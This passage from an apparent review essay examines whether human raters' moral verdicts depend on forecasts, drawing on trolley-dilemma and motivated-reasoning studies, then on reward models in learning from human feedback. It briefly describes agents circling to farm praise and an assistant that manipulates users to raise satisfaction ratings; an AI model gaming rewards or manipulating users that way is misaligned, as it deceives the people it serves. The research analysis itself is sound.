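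These associations did not differ significantly between the two types of dilemma, so beliefs about results seem to matter even for the refusals that look most like rule-following. But among people with the same beliefs, the estimated odds of choosing to kill were still about 3.5 times as high in an impersonal dilemma as in a personal one. Action-based value, which *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* illustrates with the thought "I don't lie because lying is wrong", could therefore still play a large part.

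Participants who were more sympathetic to consequentialist ethics gave more weight to the chance that the five would die, while those who were more averse to ethical risks gave more weight to the victim's chance of dying. Raters could therefore agree about the probabilities and still differ in how much their approval depended on them.

### From "will" to "100%"

The first study shows only that beliefs and choices are correlated. In the second, Shou and colleagues tried to change the beliefs. They gave eight of the dilemmas to 272 new participants. One group read that the five workers "will" survive, and the other that they had a "100% chance" of surviving. Both versions treated the victim's death in the same way. This comes close to the test of the forecasting claim described earlier.

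In the "will" group, 35.5 percent thought it morally better to push the man off the footbridge, compared with 43.3 percent in the "100%" group. Support for killing was also higher in the "100%" group for the other reported dilemmas, by amounts ranging from 4 points for the switch to 14 points for a personal dilemma called "burning". Participants saw the wording before they gave a verdict, so a wish to defend a verdict can't explain why the groups differed. Some refusals in the "will" group probably rested on unstated doubts.

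Still, nearly 57 percent of the "100%" group refused to push. Some of them may resemble the rater who never approves a deception, however likely it is to succeed. Others may not have believed the number. Shou and colleagues point out that people who already doubt a claim may still doubt it when it is labelled "100%". They also mention a possible bias in the other direction. Seeing numbers may lead people to think more analytically, which could increase support for killing without changing anyone's expectations. The eight-point difference is therefore only a rough guide to how many refusals came from doubt.

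Larger changes in probability have larger effects. In an earlier experiment, Shou and Song lowered the stated probabilities from 100 percent to 80, 50 and 20 percent, and about four in five participants eventually changed their decision. In another, where the victim was certain to die if the agent acted, most people who had chosen to kill changed their minds as soon as the deaths of the five became less than certain. They considered one certain death worse than a 50 percent chance of five deaths, even though that chance averages 2.5 deaths.

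A rater like this relies on forecasts but doesn't try to get the best average result. The rater may reject an email that is certain to disappoint a client and choose one that will probably do more damage, because that damage might not happen. A company that assumed its raters were maximising expected value would then misjudge what they expected.

### Plans that seem unlikely to work

In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues had participants judge a set of dilemmas, then asked them what would really happen if someone acted as the stories described. As Shou and colleagues recount, people who expected worse results had endorsed the actions less. Greene and colleagues called this "unconscious realism" because people seemed to replace the story's assumptions with more realistic ones of their own. But the participants gave their verdicts first, so they may have adjusted their expectations to match.

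Later researchers varied the plausibility of the plan in advance. Körner and colleagues changed how likely a killing was to save the five and how likely a better alternative was to exist. Participants judged the killing more appropriate when the plan was plausible. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (Carron, Blanc and Brigaud, 2022) used the same approach with 320 French students. In its story, a doctor can save five patients by taking oxygen from a sixth, who will then die. The plausible version gives the plan a 100 percent chance of success and explains why the doctor can't transfer patients or get oxygen from another hospital. The other version leaves both points in doubt.

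Participants rated how appropriate it would be to take the oxygen and whether they would do it. They were more willing to take it in the version where the plan could plausibly work, but did not judge it any more appropriate. Half of the participants read about a waterborne infection and antibiotics instead of Covid-19 and oxygen. They found this story less realistic, but that made no difference to their answers.

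People were not fully convinced by the guarantee that pushing the man would save the five. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the chance of saving the five at 4.87 with the guarantee and 3.56 without it. This supports the suspicion that some people who refused to push the man at "100%" still doubted that it would work. But ratings of realism and plausibility together explained only 9 percent of the variation in what participants said they would do, so doubts about the plan are far from fully explaining their answers.

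In a second study, *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024), Carron, Brigaud and colleagues gave half of their 334 participants only the questions, such as whether they would push a stranger onto the tracks to save five workers. The other half also read the full footbridge story and two similar ones, which said that the killing was the only way to save the five and that it would succeed. Those who read the stories were more willing to kill, by about half a point out of 6, but again did not judge it more appropriate. They also thought the plans somewhat more plausible, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in willingness, so the stories must have affected people mainly in some other way.

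Carron and colleagues suggest that people judge whether an act is appropriate mainly by moral rules, and decide what they would do mainly by what they expect to happen. If so, a rater's verdict on an email may involve less forecasting than the same person's decision to send one. But the evidence for such a clear division is mixed. Körner and colleagues found that plausibility affected judgments of appropriateness. In a smaller experiment with 140 people, Carron and colleagues found that the plan's expected success correlated weakly with both judgments (0.18) and choices (0.22). The participants who read "will" or "100%" were also making a judgment, since they were asked which option was morally better.

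### Wrongs that hurt nobody

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people often condemn acts without having reasons. On his view, a moral judgment usually begins as a gut reaction, and people then look for principles to support it. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto take this view as one of their starting points in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*.

Haidt's best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once. They use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say it was wrong, and many mention the risk of birth defects. When an interviewer reminds them of the contraception, they often drop this reason and look for another. Some end up saying they know it was wrong but can't explain why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. Since the story seems to rule out every bad result, people who still say it was wrong after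 the interview don't seem to be basing their verdict on a forecast.

This depends on people accepting that the act was harmless. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many participants did not believe it was. For example, someone might expect the siblings to regret that night years later, and the interviewer's point about contraception would not change that expectation. People may also think some harm is likely but struggle to name one that satisfies an interviewer.

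The disbelief makes moral dumbfounding weaker evidence against the forecasting claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. People may have condemned the siblings first and then assumed that somebody would get hurt. Similarly, a rater might reject the concealing email, hear that this client will never learn of the delay, and answer that clients always find out. We can't tell from that answer whether the rater's expectation of discovery led to the rejection or resulted from it.

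### Moral arguments that change predictions

In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Liu and Ditto looked for the second pattern. In one study, people considered four policies: capital punishment, forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research, and promoting condom use in sex education. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, the participants were 1,567 visitors to a research website run by Haidt. They rated how wrong they thought each policy was even if it achieved its aims, and then answered questions about its costs and benefits.

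People who thought a policy wrong regardless of its benefits tended to expect fewer benefits and more drawbacks. The more someone considered condom education wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less they believed that condoms prevented either, and the more they believed that promoting condoms encouraged teenagers to have sex. Liu and Ditto found the same pattern in the footbridge dilemma, where those who thought it inherently wrong to sacrifice the man thought he was less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more.

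These correlations could still come from people forecasting a policy's outcome first and then judging the policy. Participants had to suppose that a policy worked, but unconscious realism suggests that people aren't good at this. Someone who opposes capital punishment because they think it fails to deter murder may call it wrong "even if" it deters, without really imagining that it does.

Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment, measuring people's moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after each person read one of two essays. One essay argued that the death penalty is inherently moral, and the other that it is inherently immoral. Neither mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other benefit or drawback.

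The essays changed readers' moral views in the intended directions, and they also changed readers' predictions. Readers of the essay against the death penalty came to think the penalty was less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. Readers of the other essay came to expect more benefits and fewer harms. Neither essay gave any information about results, so a person who forecast the results first and then judged the policy had no reason to change the forecast. An essay about the wrongness of killing might remind some readers of wrongful executions they already knew about, but it is harder to see why it would make them think the death penalty prevents less crime.

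Liu and colleagues report the direction of these changes but not their size, so their account shows that verdicts influence forecasts, but not how strongly. They explain this influence as a search for moral coherence. People are uncomfortable believing that the right act has the worse results. Their gut reaction to an act is hard to change, so they mostly adjust their beliefs about its costs and benefits. A person who hates the idea of pushing the man may picture his pain vividly and begin to doubt that he is big enough to stop a trolley.

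Shou's participants gave this combination of answers. In the personal dilemmas, they were more sure that the victim would die and less sure that the five would survive. The estimates alone don't show whether participants had sensible doubts about unlikely plans or gave these answers because they disliked the plans.

The link between moral views and factual beliefs was stronger among people who had firm moral convictions or considered themselves well informed. It was also somewhat stronger among conservatives, but *Key Insight*, a commentary on the research from the Cultural Cognition Project, stresses that this difference was modest and that liberals showed the same pattern. The commentary also argues that people can especially easily distort their reasoning about consequences to fit their moral views, because the evidence is often uncertain, and that reflective people may be better at doing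 so. So a company couldn't assume that thoughtful and experienced raters would keep their forecasts separate from their verdicts.

People can similarly adjust how they describe the act itself. *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* describes an experiment in which participants read about organs being taken from a patient in an irreversible coma. The medical facts were the same for everyone, but some read a version that presented the removal in a morally good light and others read one that presented it in a bad light. Those who read the favourable version were more likely to say that the donor was already dead and that the surgery had not caused the death.

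This matters for rules as well as forecasts. A rule against killing doesn't apply here if nobody was killed. Similarly, a rater with a rule against deception could approve a convenient email after deciding that "proceeding as planned" was true enough. The rater would predict nothing and could sincerely claim to have followed the rule, even though the verdict had determined how the rule applied.

The adjustment may also affect how people treat evidence. In a study reported in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, participants rated morally offensive research findings as less plausible than neutral ones (averages of 3.25 and 3.62) and found the offensive research less convincing. The reports they read differed in content, which may explain some of the gap. But a rater who finds deception offensive might similarly be slow to believe data showing that clients seldom discover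 it.

Raters might not see this as a mistake. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence didn't support. For example, someone may think that a good friend ought to believe in a friend's innocence. Telling raters who think this way to "be objective" would not necessarily stop them.

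### Checking for justification after the fact

Shou and colleagues knew that their participants might be choosing first and then adjusting their probability estimates to justify the choice, so they tested for it. They repeated four dilemmas, including the footbridge, with a third option added. In one version, this option was much better than the other two. For instance, in a dilemma about toxic fumes in a hospital, participants could activate a ventilation lockdown that kept the fumes out of every room. Anyone who preferred this option no longer had to defend either killing or refusing to kill, so if their earlier estimates had been justifications, they should now change.

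But adding any third option might affect the estimates just by giving people more to think about. Shou and colleagues therefore included another version with a terrible third option, such as spreading the fumes throughout the hospital. The four probabilities did not differ significantly between the original dilemmas and either new version.

This is some evidence that people were not inventing probabilities to defend a choice. But the same 84 people estimated the same probabilities more than once, and may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent. The check also covered only four of the 18 dilemmas, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out an effect, especially a small one.

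A more basic problem is that the check removes the need to justify a choice, but not the moral reaction to the act. Someone who has picked the ventilation lockdown may still be appalled by the thought of killing the patient, and Liu and Ditto's explanation requires only this reaction. Their participants' factual beliefs changed after they read essays about the death penalty, even though they never had to choose between executing anybody and letting others die. So we would expect an unchanged estimate in the new version whether the forecast is sincere or depends on disgust at the act.

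The two experiments that changed something in advance are more informative than the check, and their findings don't conflict. Some verdicts changed when Shou and colleagues made the outcomes more certain, and predictions changed when Liu and Ditto gave people moral arguments. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes moral attitudes and factual beliefs as influencing each other repeatedly until they fit together. For example, a rater may dislike the concealing email, overestimate the chance of discovery because of that dislike, and then reject the email more confidently because of the risk.

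Experiments on the death penalty suggest that people would often still approve of an action without the forecast of a good outcome. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists* reports four experiments with Japanese supporters of the death penalty. Some were retributivists, who support it because they think murderers deserve to die. In the first experiment, participants read an essay denying that the death penalty deters crime. The essay did not reduce support among the retributivists or among the other supporters, for whom deterrence might seem essential.

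The essay may not have convinced participants, or they may have had other reasons for their view. But in the third experiment, learning that 4.1 percent of convictions were false reduced support in both groups, although the fourth experiment gave a conflicting result. A rater could likewise keep their view on hearing that discovery was less likely, but change it on learning that the email would get an innocent colleague fired.

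### What a rater's prediction can show

Suppose a company asks 100 raters to judge the email that hides the delay from the client, and to estimate the chance that the client will discover the delay. Based on the evidence, the chance is about 20 percent. Half of the raters object to any deception, so they reject the email, and their dislike of it leads them to estimate 50 percent. The other half don't object to all deception. They estimate 20 percent and approve the email.

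The company compares these answers with the earlier calculation, in which concealment is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below about 28 percent. Every rater who gave a higher estimate rejected the email, and every rater who gave a lower one approved it, so each verdict is consistent with the rater's forecast. But if the chance of discovery fell to 5 percent, the raters who approved the email would still approve it, and the others would still object to deceiving the client.

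A prediction that fits the verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict came from the prediction. Even an honest rater may not notice that a moral reaction has affected what they expect. Asking for the prediction first might help a little, because the rater won't yet have written down a verdict. But they will already have read the email, and may have disliked it from the first line.

The company can learn more from predictions that don't fit the verdict. If a rater says the client will certainly never find out and everyone will be better off, but still rejects the email, those expectations can't be the reason. Coherence makes such cases rarer, because a rater who follows a rule will tend to find some bad result to go with it. The company would then underestimate how many raters follow rules.

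The company could also compare predictions with what happens when it sends the emails. A rater who accurately estimates the risks of honest emails, but consistently overestimates the chance that deceptive ones will be discovered, may be letting disapproval affect the estimate. They may also be wrong about how often clients discover deception. In that case, showing them the true figures should correct the estimate and, if their approval depends on it, change their verdict too.

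A better experiment would vary both the forecast and the moral judgment. Some raters would take the earlier test, in which they learn that discovery is very unlikely. Others would read an argument that deceiving clients is wrong in itself, which doesn't mention results, and the company would see whether they now thought discovery more likely. A rater might respond to both. The company would also have to check that raters believed the new information, since the French students weren't fully convinced by a guarantee of success. Without that check, it couldn't distinguish a rater who rejected the figures because they disliked deception from one who accepted the figures and followed a rule against deception.

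When people justify a verdict with a rule, that rule needs checking too. Ringel and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could sacrifice one man to save 100 people. In one version the man was Black and the people saved were members of the New York Philharmonic, and in the other he was white and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were less willing to sacrifice the Black man, saying that killing a person is never justified, but they rejected that principle when the victim was white. In a related study, conservatives were more forgiving of civilian deaths in war when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did.

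So a rater who writes "we never deceive clients" may explain their own reasons no more reliably than one who writes "the client will find out". The company could test whether the rater applies the rule consistently by showing them the same deceptive email addressed to a client they like and to one they strongly dislike.

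## What people's feedback to learning agents measures

When people train an agent to play a game, researchers know what each outcome is worth, so they can calculate several quantities and check which one people's scores resemble. The main candidates are the reward for the present step, the action's Q-value and its advantage. A single verdict on an email doesn't allow this comparison, so it can't show whether the rater was forecasting. Researchers also have a practical reason to make the comparison, since a training algorithm has to assume which quantity a score measures.

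An advantage is an action's Q-value minus the return expected from the agent's usual behaviour in that situation, or from the best behaviour. If the comparison is with the best, the advantage is never above 0, and the shortfall is the regret. The two emails about the delay look very different on these measures:

| Quantity | Admits the delay | Conceals the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reward this week | 1 | 3 |
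| Q-value at γ = 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Advantage compared with the best email | 0 | −1.6 |

Only this week's reward favours concealment.

### Trainers with two keys

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to praise it and another to criticise it. The agent learns to predict the score this person would give each action and takes the action with the highest predicted score, which makes TAMER a form of myopic training.

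Knox and Stone ignored later scores, reasoning that the trainer had already taken later effects into account. They treated the trainer's response as a direct label on the action, because an attentive person can consider an action's long-term effects and respond almost at once. The algorithm therefore did not need to assign credit. Shah used a similar argument against Ngo eleven years later, although Knox and Stone wanted faster learning, not safety.

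Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, a game of fitting falling blocks into complete lines. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while programs that learned without a trainer had cleared five or fewer. But after thousands of games, some of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better.

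Myopic training on people's scores can therefore work, but the trainers may not have been looking ahead. An experienced player may dislike a gap under a block out of habit, because gaps have caused trouble before.

### Too much praise

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone tested which discount factor (γ) suits human scores best. They used records of 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley by driving back and forth to gain speed. They modelled each trainer's scores and had a new agent maximise the predicted scores at various discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. Cars that drove worse tended to collect more predicted praise.

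The original trainers had worked with a myopic agent and might have adapted to it. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained a robot that used one of five discount factors from the start, in a maze of 30 squares. Again, the robots reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose.

Trainers' foresight could explain why an agent that learns from their feedback prefers a longer route to its goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, nothing else matters, and the trainer scores each move by its undiscounted Q-value. Every move then scores 1, so a three-move route earns 3 and a six-move route earns 6. An agent that adds up the scores counts the same success at every step, so it prefers the six-move route.

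Knox and Stone instead proposed that people praise more than they criticise, an explanation that doesn't require trainers to predict anything. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more praise than criticism in total, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game. If walking in a circle earns more praise than criticism, an agent that values all future praise equally will circle forever, because reaching the goal ends both the task and the praise. Knox and Stone called this the problem of positive circuits. The scores of 35 of the 42 maze trainers contained at least one such circuit.

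In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) repeated the maze experiment with one change. Reaching the goal now sent the robot back to the start, where it could go on earning praise. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 did about as well as myopic ones. This fits the praise explanation better than the double-counting one, because if trainers had been reporting Q-values, the scores would have been highest next to the goal, and a far-sighted robot would still have had a reason to linger there.

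The success of myopic training is only weak evidence that trainers forecast outcomes, because a trainer who praised any move that looked purposeful could have produced the same results.

Knox and Stone also found that myopic robots coped badly with a change to the maze. They blocked the usual path for robots that had learned to reach the goal reliably. Of the 19 robots with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, nine found another way within 100 steps. Only one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 1 did so, and none with γ below 0.9. The myopic robots had learned which moves their trainers liked, but not where the trainers wanted them to go. Any foresight in the trainers' scores applied to the maze as it was during training.

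### The dog that took a detour

Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

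The dog's behaviour didn't depend on the feedback. In the first two rounds, one group saw it walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take an unnecessarily long detour around them, and a third saw it take the shortest permitted route. In the third round, all three groups saw the long detour. The table shows how participants scored the dog's first step in that round.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score | Median score |
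|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

Typical trainers praised a step if their dog had been behaving badly, and punished the same step in the same place if it had not. A fixed reward for that step cannot be both positive and negative. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback is more like an advantage, which compares an action with what the agent usually does.

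They illustrate the idea with a choice between three actions, which we can replace with three emails. Suppose the third is a vague email that neither admits nor denies the delay, with a Q-value of 3.8. If the assistant nearly always conceals delays, its usual return is about 3.0 and the vague email has an advantage of 0.8. Once it nearly always admits them, its usual return is about 4.6 and the vague email's advantage is −0.8. A rater could therefore approve the vague email in January and reject it in June without being inconsistent. When the assistant always writes the honest email, that email's advantage is 0. Trainers tend to give less feedback as an agent improves, and this may be why, though they may also be getting tired.

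The dog's scores fit this account only partly. A dog that has always taken the detour is doing no better or worse than usual, so its step should score about 0, but trainers gave it −18.3. They punished it at least as much as the dog that had got worse. They had seen examples of good behaviour beforehand and may have compared the dog with those, or they may have been annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of correction. The standard people use seems to change with the agent's behaviour without exactly matching its average.

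MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH for feedback of this kind. It uses each score directly to make the action more or less likely, instead of storing the score as the action's value. In one demonstration, they used many rapid rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball. When they later rewarded it just once for staying still, it moved forward, because the reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted and so lowered the stored value of staying. With COACH, any positive score strengthens the action. Using COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although one of the researchers trained it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a variant of COACH settles on a stable behaviour if the feedback is exactly the advantage.

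An advantage is the difference between two expected returns, so a trainer who calculated one would have to forecast. But a trainer can notice improvement without forecasting, for example by seeing that the dog walked on the green squares last time and didn't this time. The experiment shows that people compare the action with something, but not that they predict its outcome.

### A clip that ends before the crash

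Researchers later moved from scoring single steps to comparing short clips of behaviour, known as segments. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains many such choices. Researchers usually assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people prefer the clip with the lower regret. Let V* be the highest return an agent could expect from a situation if it acted as well as possible from then on. If chance plays no part in what an action leads to,

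regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)].

V*(start) is the most the agent could have earned from the start of the clip. The part in brackets is what it earned during the clip plus V*(end), the most it can still earn afterwards. Estimating V*(end) involves a forecast, because it depends on events that the clip doesn't show.

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash, when the driver can no longer avoid it. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. They assign no values to these outcomes, so suppose that a scrape is worth −1, a crash −10 and everything else 0.

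| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V*(start) | 0 | −1 |
| Rewards in the clip | 0 | −1 |
| V*(end) | −10 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

Both models allow for some randomness in people's choices. If one clip is better than the other by *d*, a person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Under the partial return model, the car heading for the wall is better by 1, so the model predicts that about 73 percent of people will prefer it. Under the regret model, the car that escapes is better by 10, so the predicted share is more than 99.99 percent. Knox and colleagues expect their readers to prefer the car that escapes.

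The predicted preference depends on the forecast. If the first driver could still swerve and get away with a scrape, V*(end) would be −1 and the regret would fall from 10 to 1. Only about 73 percent of people should then prefer the car that escapes, although neither clip has changed.

V* also forecasts what the best possible driver could do next, not what this driver will do. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, which assumes only that people understand what follows from the behaviour they are judging. The difference matters for the concealing email, whose Q-value was 3.0 if the assistant would apologise when caught but 1.2 if it would deny everything. A rater who assumes the best about the assistant's later conduct will overrate the email if the assistant would actually deny everything.

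### Choices in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Each step costs $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. Each coin adds $1, each roadblock subtracts $1, reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

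Each model was tested on choices that had not been used to fit it. The test used cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people actually made. Guessing has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to giving the chosen clip a probability of roughly 50, 54 and 57 percent on a typical choice, so the regret model predicted better but left most of the variation unexplained.

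More direct evidence for foresight comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Among these pairs, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more between start and end, with correlations of at least 0.3. Counting only the rewards inside the clips would not produce this preference, so people were responding to something about where the van ended up.

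Participants may have chosen between clips without calculating prospects. Someone who prefers clips that end closer to the destination would often make the same choices by glancing at the map. Strictly, the regret model means only that people choose as if they had calculated regret. Still, participants had only just learned the game, so they had little time to form habits about particular squares.

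The delivery game also can't show how people treat luck, because nothing in it happened by chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1 percent chance of paying $100, so buying it loses $1 on average. A clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a partial return of 98. For games of chance, Knox and colleagues use a version of regret based on each action's Q-value. Under this measure, buying the ticket is a $1 mistake whether or not it wins. They suspect that people can judge by either measure, depending on how researchers train them and ask the question.

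### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but an algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it will learn advantages and use them as rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out when this matters.

Treating advantages as rewards does no harm if the algorithm learns them exactly. The best action in every situation has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. The agent's total from any point onwards therefore can't exceed 0, and it gets 0 by always taking the best action, so it can choose by the current advantage alone. The honest email is worth 0 and the concealing one −1.6, however far ahead the agent looks and whatever the discount factor. The agent even learns faster than it would from the true rewards, because each mistake gets a negative reward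 immediately.

However, comparisons don't tell the algorithm where zero is. If it adds the same amount to every step, the totals for two clips of equal length rise equally, and it predicts the same choices as before. The error can still change what the agent does. Suppose each step costs a delivery van 1. A step towards the destination has an advantage of 0, and a step away has −2, because the van has wasted that step and must spend another undoing it. Now suppose the algorithm has learned both values 1.5 too high:

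| Step | True advantage | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | 0 | 1.5 |
| Away from it | −2 | −0.5 |
| One step each way | −2 | 1.0 |

A van that adds up these values without discounting can earn 1 each time it goes back and forth, so it never makes the delivery. If the learned values were too low instead, an agent would have a reason to finish early, even in a task it should continue. A myopic van avoids both problems. It compares 1.5 with −0.5 and drives towards the destination.

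The back-and-forth van has the same problem as the robots that walked in circles for praise. People's scores might be roughly an advantage plus some extra praise at every step. This would reconcile Knox and Stone's two explanations, since the scores would contain foresight but the extra praise would still make it dangerous to add them up. It would also explain why far-sighted robots did well when the maze no longer ended at the goal, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task without an end.

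Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds, using artificial preferences based on regret. They compared an agent that treated the learned advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the learned advantages around a loop added up to more than 0 and whether the agent should finish the task. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, where every further step is worth 0, brought the best action's learned advantage closer to 0, but not all the way.

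### Judging one reply in a conversation

Chatbots usually learn from comparisons between replies to the same prompt. This removes one difficulty that MacGlashan and colleagues found, because both replies have the same baseline, which cancels out when a rater compares them. But the training treats each reply as a complete task and ignores the rest of the conversation.

Chatbot training that ignores what comes after each reply is hard to justify if the ratings are rewards for that reply alone. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it makes sense if the ratings are advantages, since raters would then have already considered how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. The training code would be the same under either interpretation, so the success of chatbots trained this way doesn't show which one is right.

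The interpretations imply different things about raters. Suppose a user makes a vague request, and the chatbot can either guess what they want or ask. A guess is worth 2 now and leads to a next reply worth 1, while a question is worth nothing now but leads to a next reply worth 5. A rater who judges only the current reply prefers the guess, by 2 to 0, but one who gives the next reply equal weight prefers the question, by 5 to 3. A company could tell some raters that the user will leave after the current reply, and others that the user will stay to answer. If only the second group preferred the question, their ratings would depend on a forecast.

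More recent work has mostly built on the idea that people judge by regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a study of how to get people to judge by a chosen model, notes that another measure, the change in expected return, also fitted people's choices better than partial return. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains language models on the premise that human feedback is "inherently prospective and counterfactual", meaning that raters look ahead and compare a reply with better ones they can imagine. That premise goes further than the delivery game can support. If the method produces better chatbots, that would show that regret is a useful formula for training, but it wouldn't show that raters had the future in mind.

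### Players who know the score

In all these experiments, the researchers told people the agent's goal. The dog had to reach the yellow square, the robot had to find water as fast as possible, and the van had to make money. Someone who knows the goal can hardly judge a step without considering whether it helps the agent get there. The results are good evidence that feedback can reflect predicted outcomes when people know the goal, but a rater who reads an email to a client may have no such goal in mind.

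The researchers could also calculate V* only because they had set the payoffs themselves. A client's trust has no preset value, so to test whether approval of the concealing email follows regret, a researcher would first have to decide how much the rater cares about deception. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a researcher can't infer this from the rater's choices without further assumptions.

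In the delivery game, moral judgment and profit both favor avoiding the sheep. Hitting one costs $50, but many people would object to it even if it cost nothing. Knox and colleagues removed participants who preferred a collision, reasonably assuming that they had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. If a different version paid $50 for each sheep hit, players who cared only about the stated payoff should prefer the clips with collisions. If many still preferred the van to go round the sheep, a regret model based on dollars would predict their choices badly, even if they understood the game well.

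## How the rating question changes what is rated

A company could ask its raters whether the email about the delay is honest, whether it breaks the firm's rules, or whether sending it is a good idea. A rater can answer these questions differently without being inconsistent, so whoever writes the instructions partly determines how much approval depends on forecasts. Researchers have compared such questions most thoroughly in mathematics, where they can grade the same reasoning with or without looking ahead.

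### Correct steps and promising steps

When a language model solves a mathematical problem, it writes out a series of steps. Developers often train a second model, called a process reward model, to grade each step. To train it, they can label each example step by whether it is correct. Or they can have a model finish the solution from that step many times, and label the step with the share of attempts that reach the right answer.

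A label for whether a step is correct can disagree with a label for how often the model succeeds from that step. For example, one solution might contain an arithmetic error that the model corrects in six of eight attempts to finish. Another might contain a correct but difficult substitution that the model uses successfully in only two of eight attempts.

| Step | Correctness label | Attempts that reach the right answer | Success rate |
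|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in the arithmetic | 0 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Correct but difficult substitution | 1 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

The wrong step has three times the success rate of the correct one. A step's success rate estimates its Q-value, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it depends on what happens after the step. If a stronger model could finish correctly from the substitution every time, the success rate would rise to 1, but the correctness label would stay the same because the step itself wouldn't have changed.

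Early instructions to raters already combined judging a step as written with some prediction of where it would lead. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people read solutions to grade-school problems and mark the first major mistake, defined as a step where "the information expressed is incorrect", or after which it would "no longer be possible to reach the correct solution" without undoing the step. Only the second half of the definition requires looking ahead. It covers steps that contain no false statement but commit the solution to a wrong method, such as deciding to add two prices when the problem requires subtracting them. For these steps, raters only had to judge whether success was still possible, not how likely it was, and they had a reference solution to help them. *AutoPRM* (2024) later used the same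 definition for its labels.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a grader without human labels for individual steps. Every step in a solution counted as correct if the final answer was right, and as wrong otherwise. Training on these labels should have produced a grader that predicts final answers, but its verdicts agreed with them only 77 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for people's step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier to learn than working out the answer.

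So a grader trained to predict outcomes may end up checking the work instead. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because in mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can bring good results. For example, an assistant that manipulates users may get better satisfaction ratings, and a grader trained on those ratings could learn to favour manipulation.

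In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label whether each step was correct in solutions to harder problems, a task they saw "no simple way to automate". They collected 800,000 labels. The model they trained with step labels solved 78 percent of a representative set of test problems, and they found that labelling steps worked significantly better than labelling final answers.

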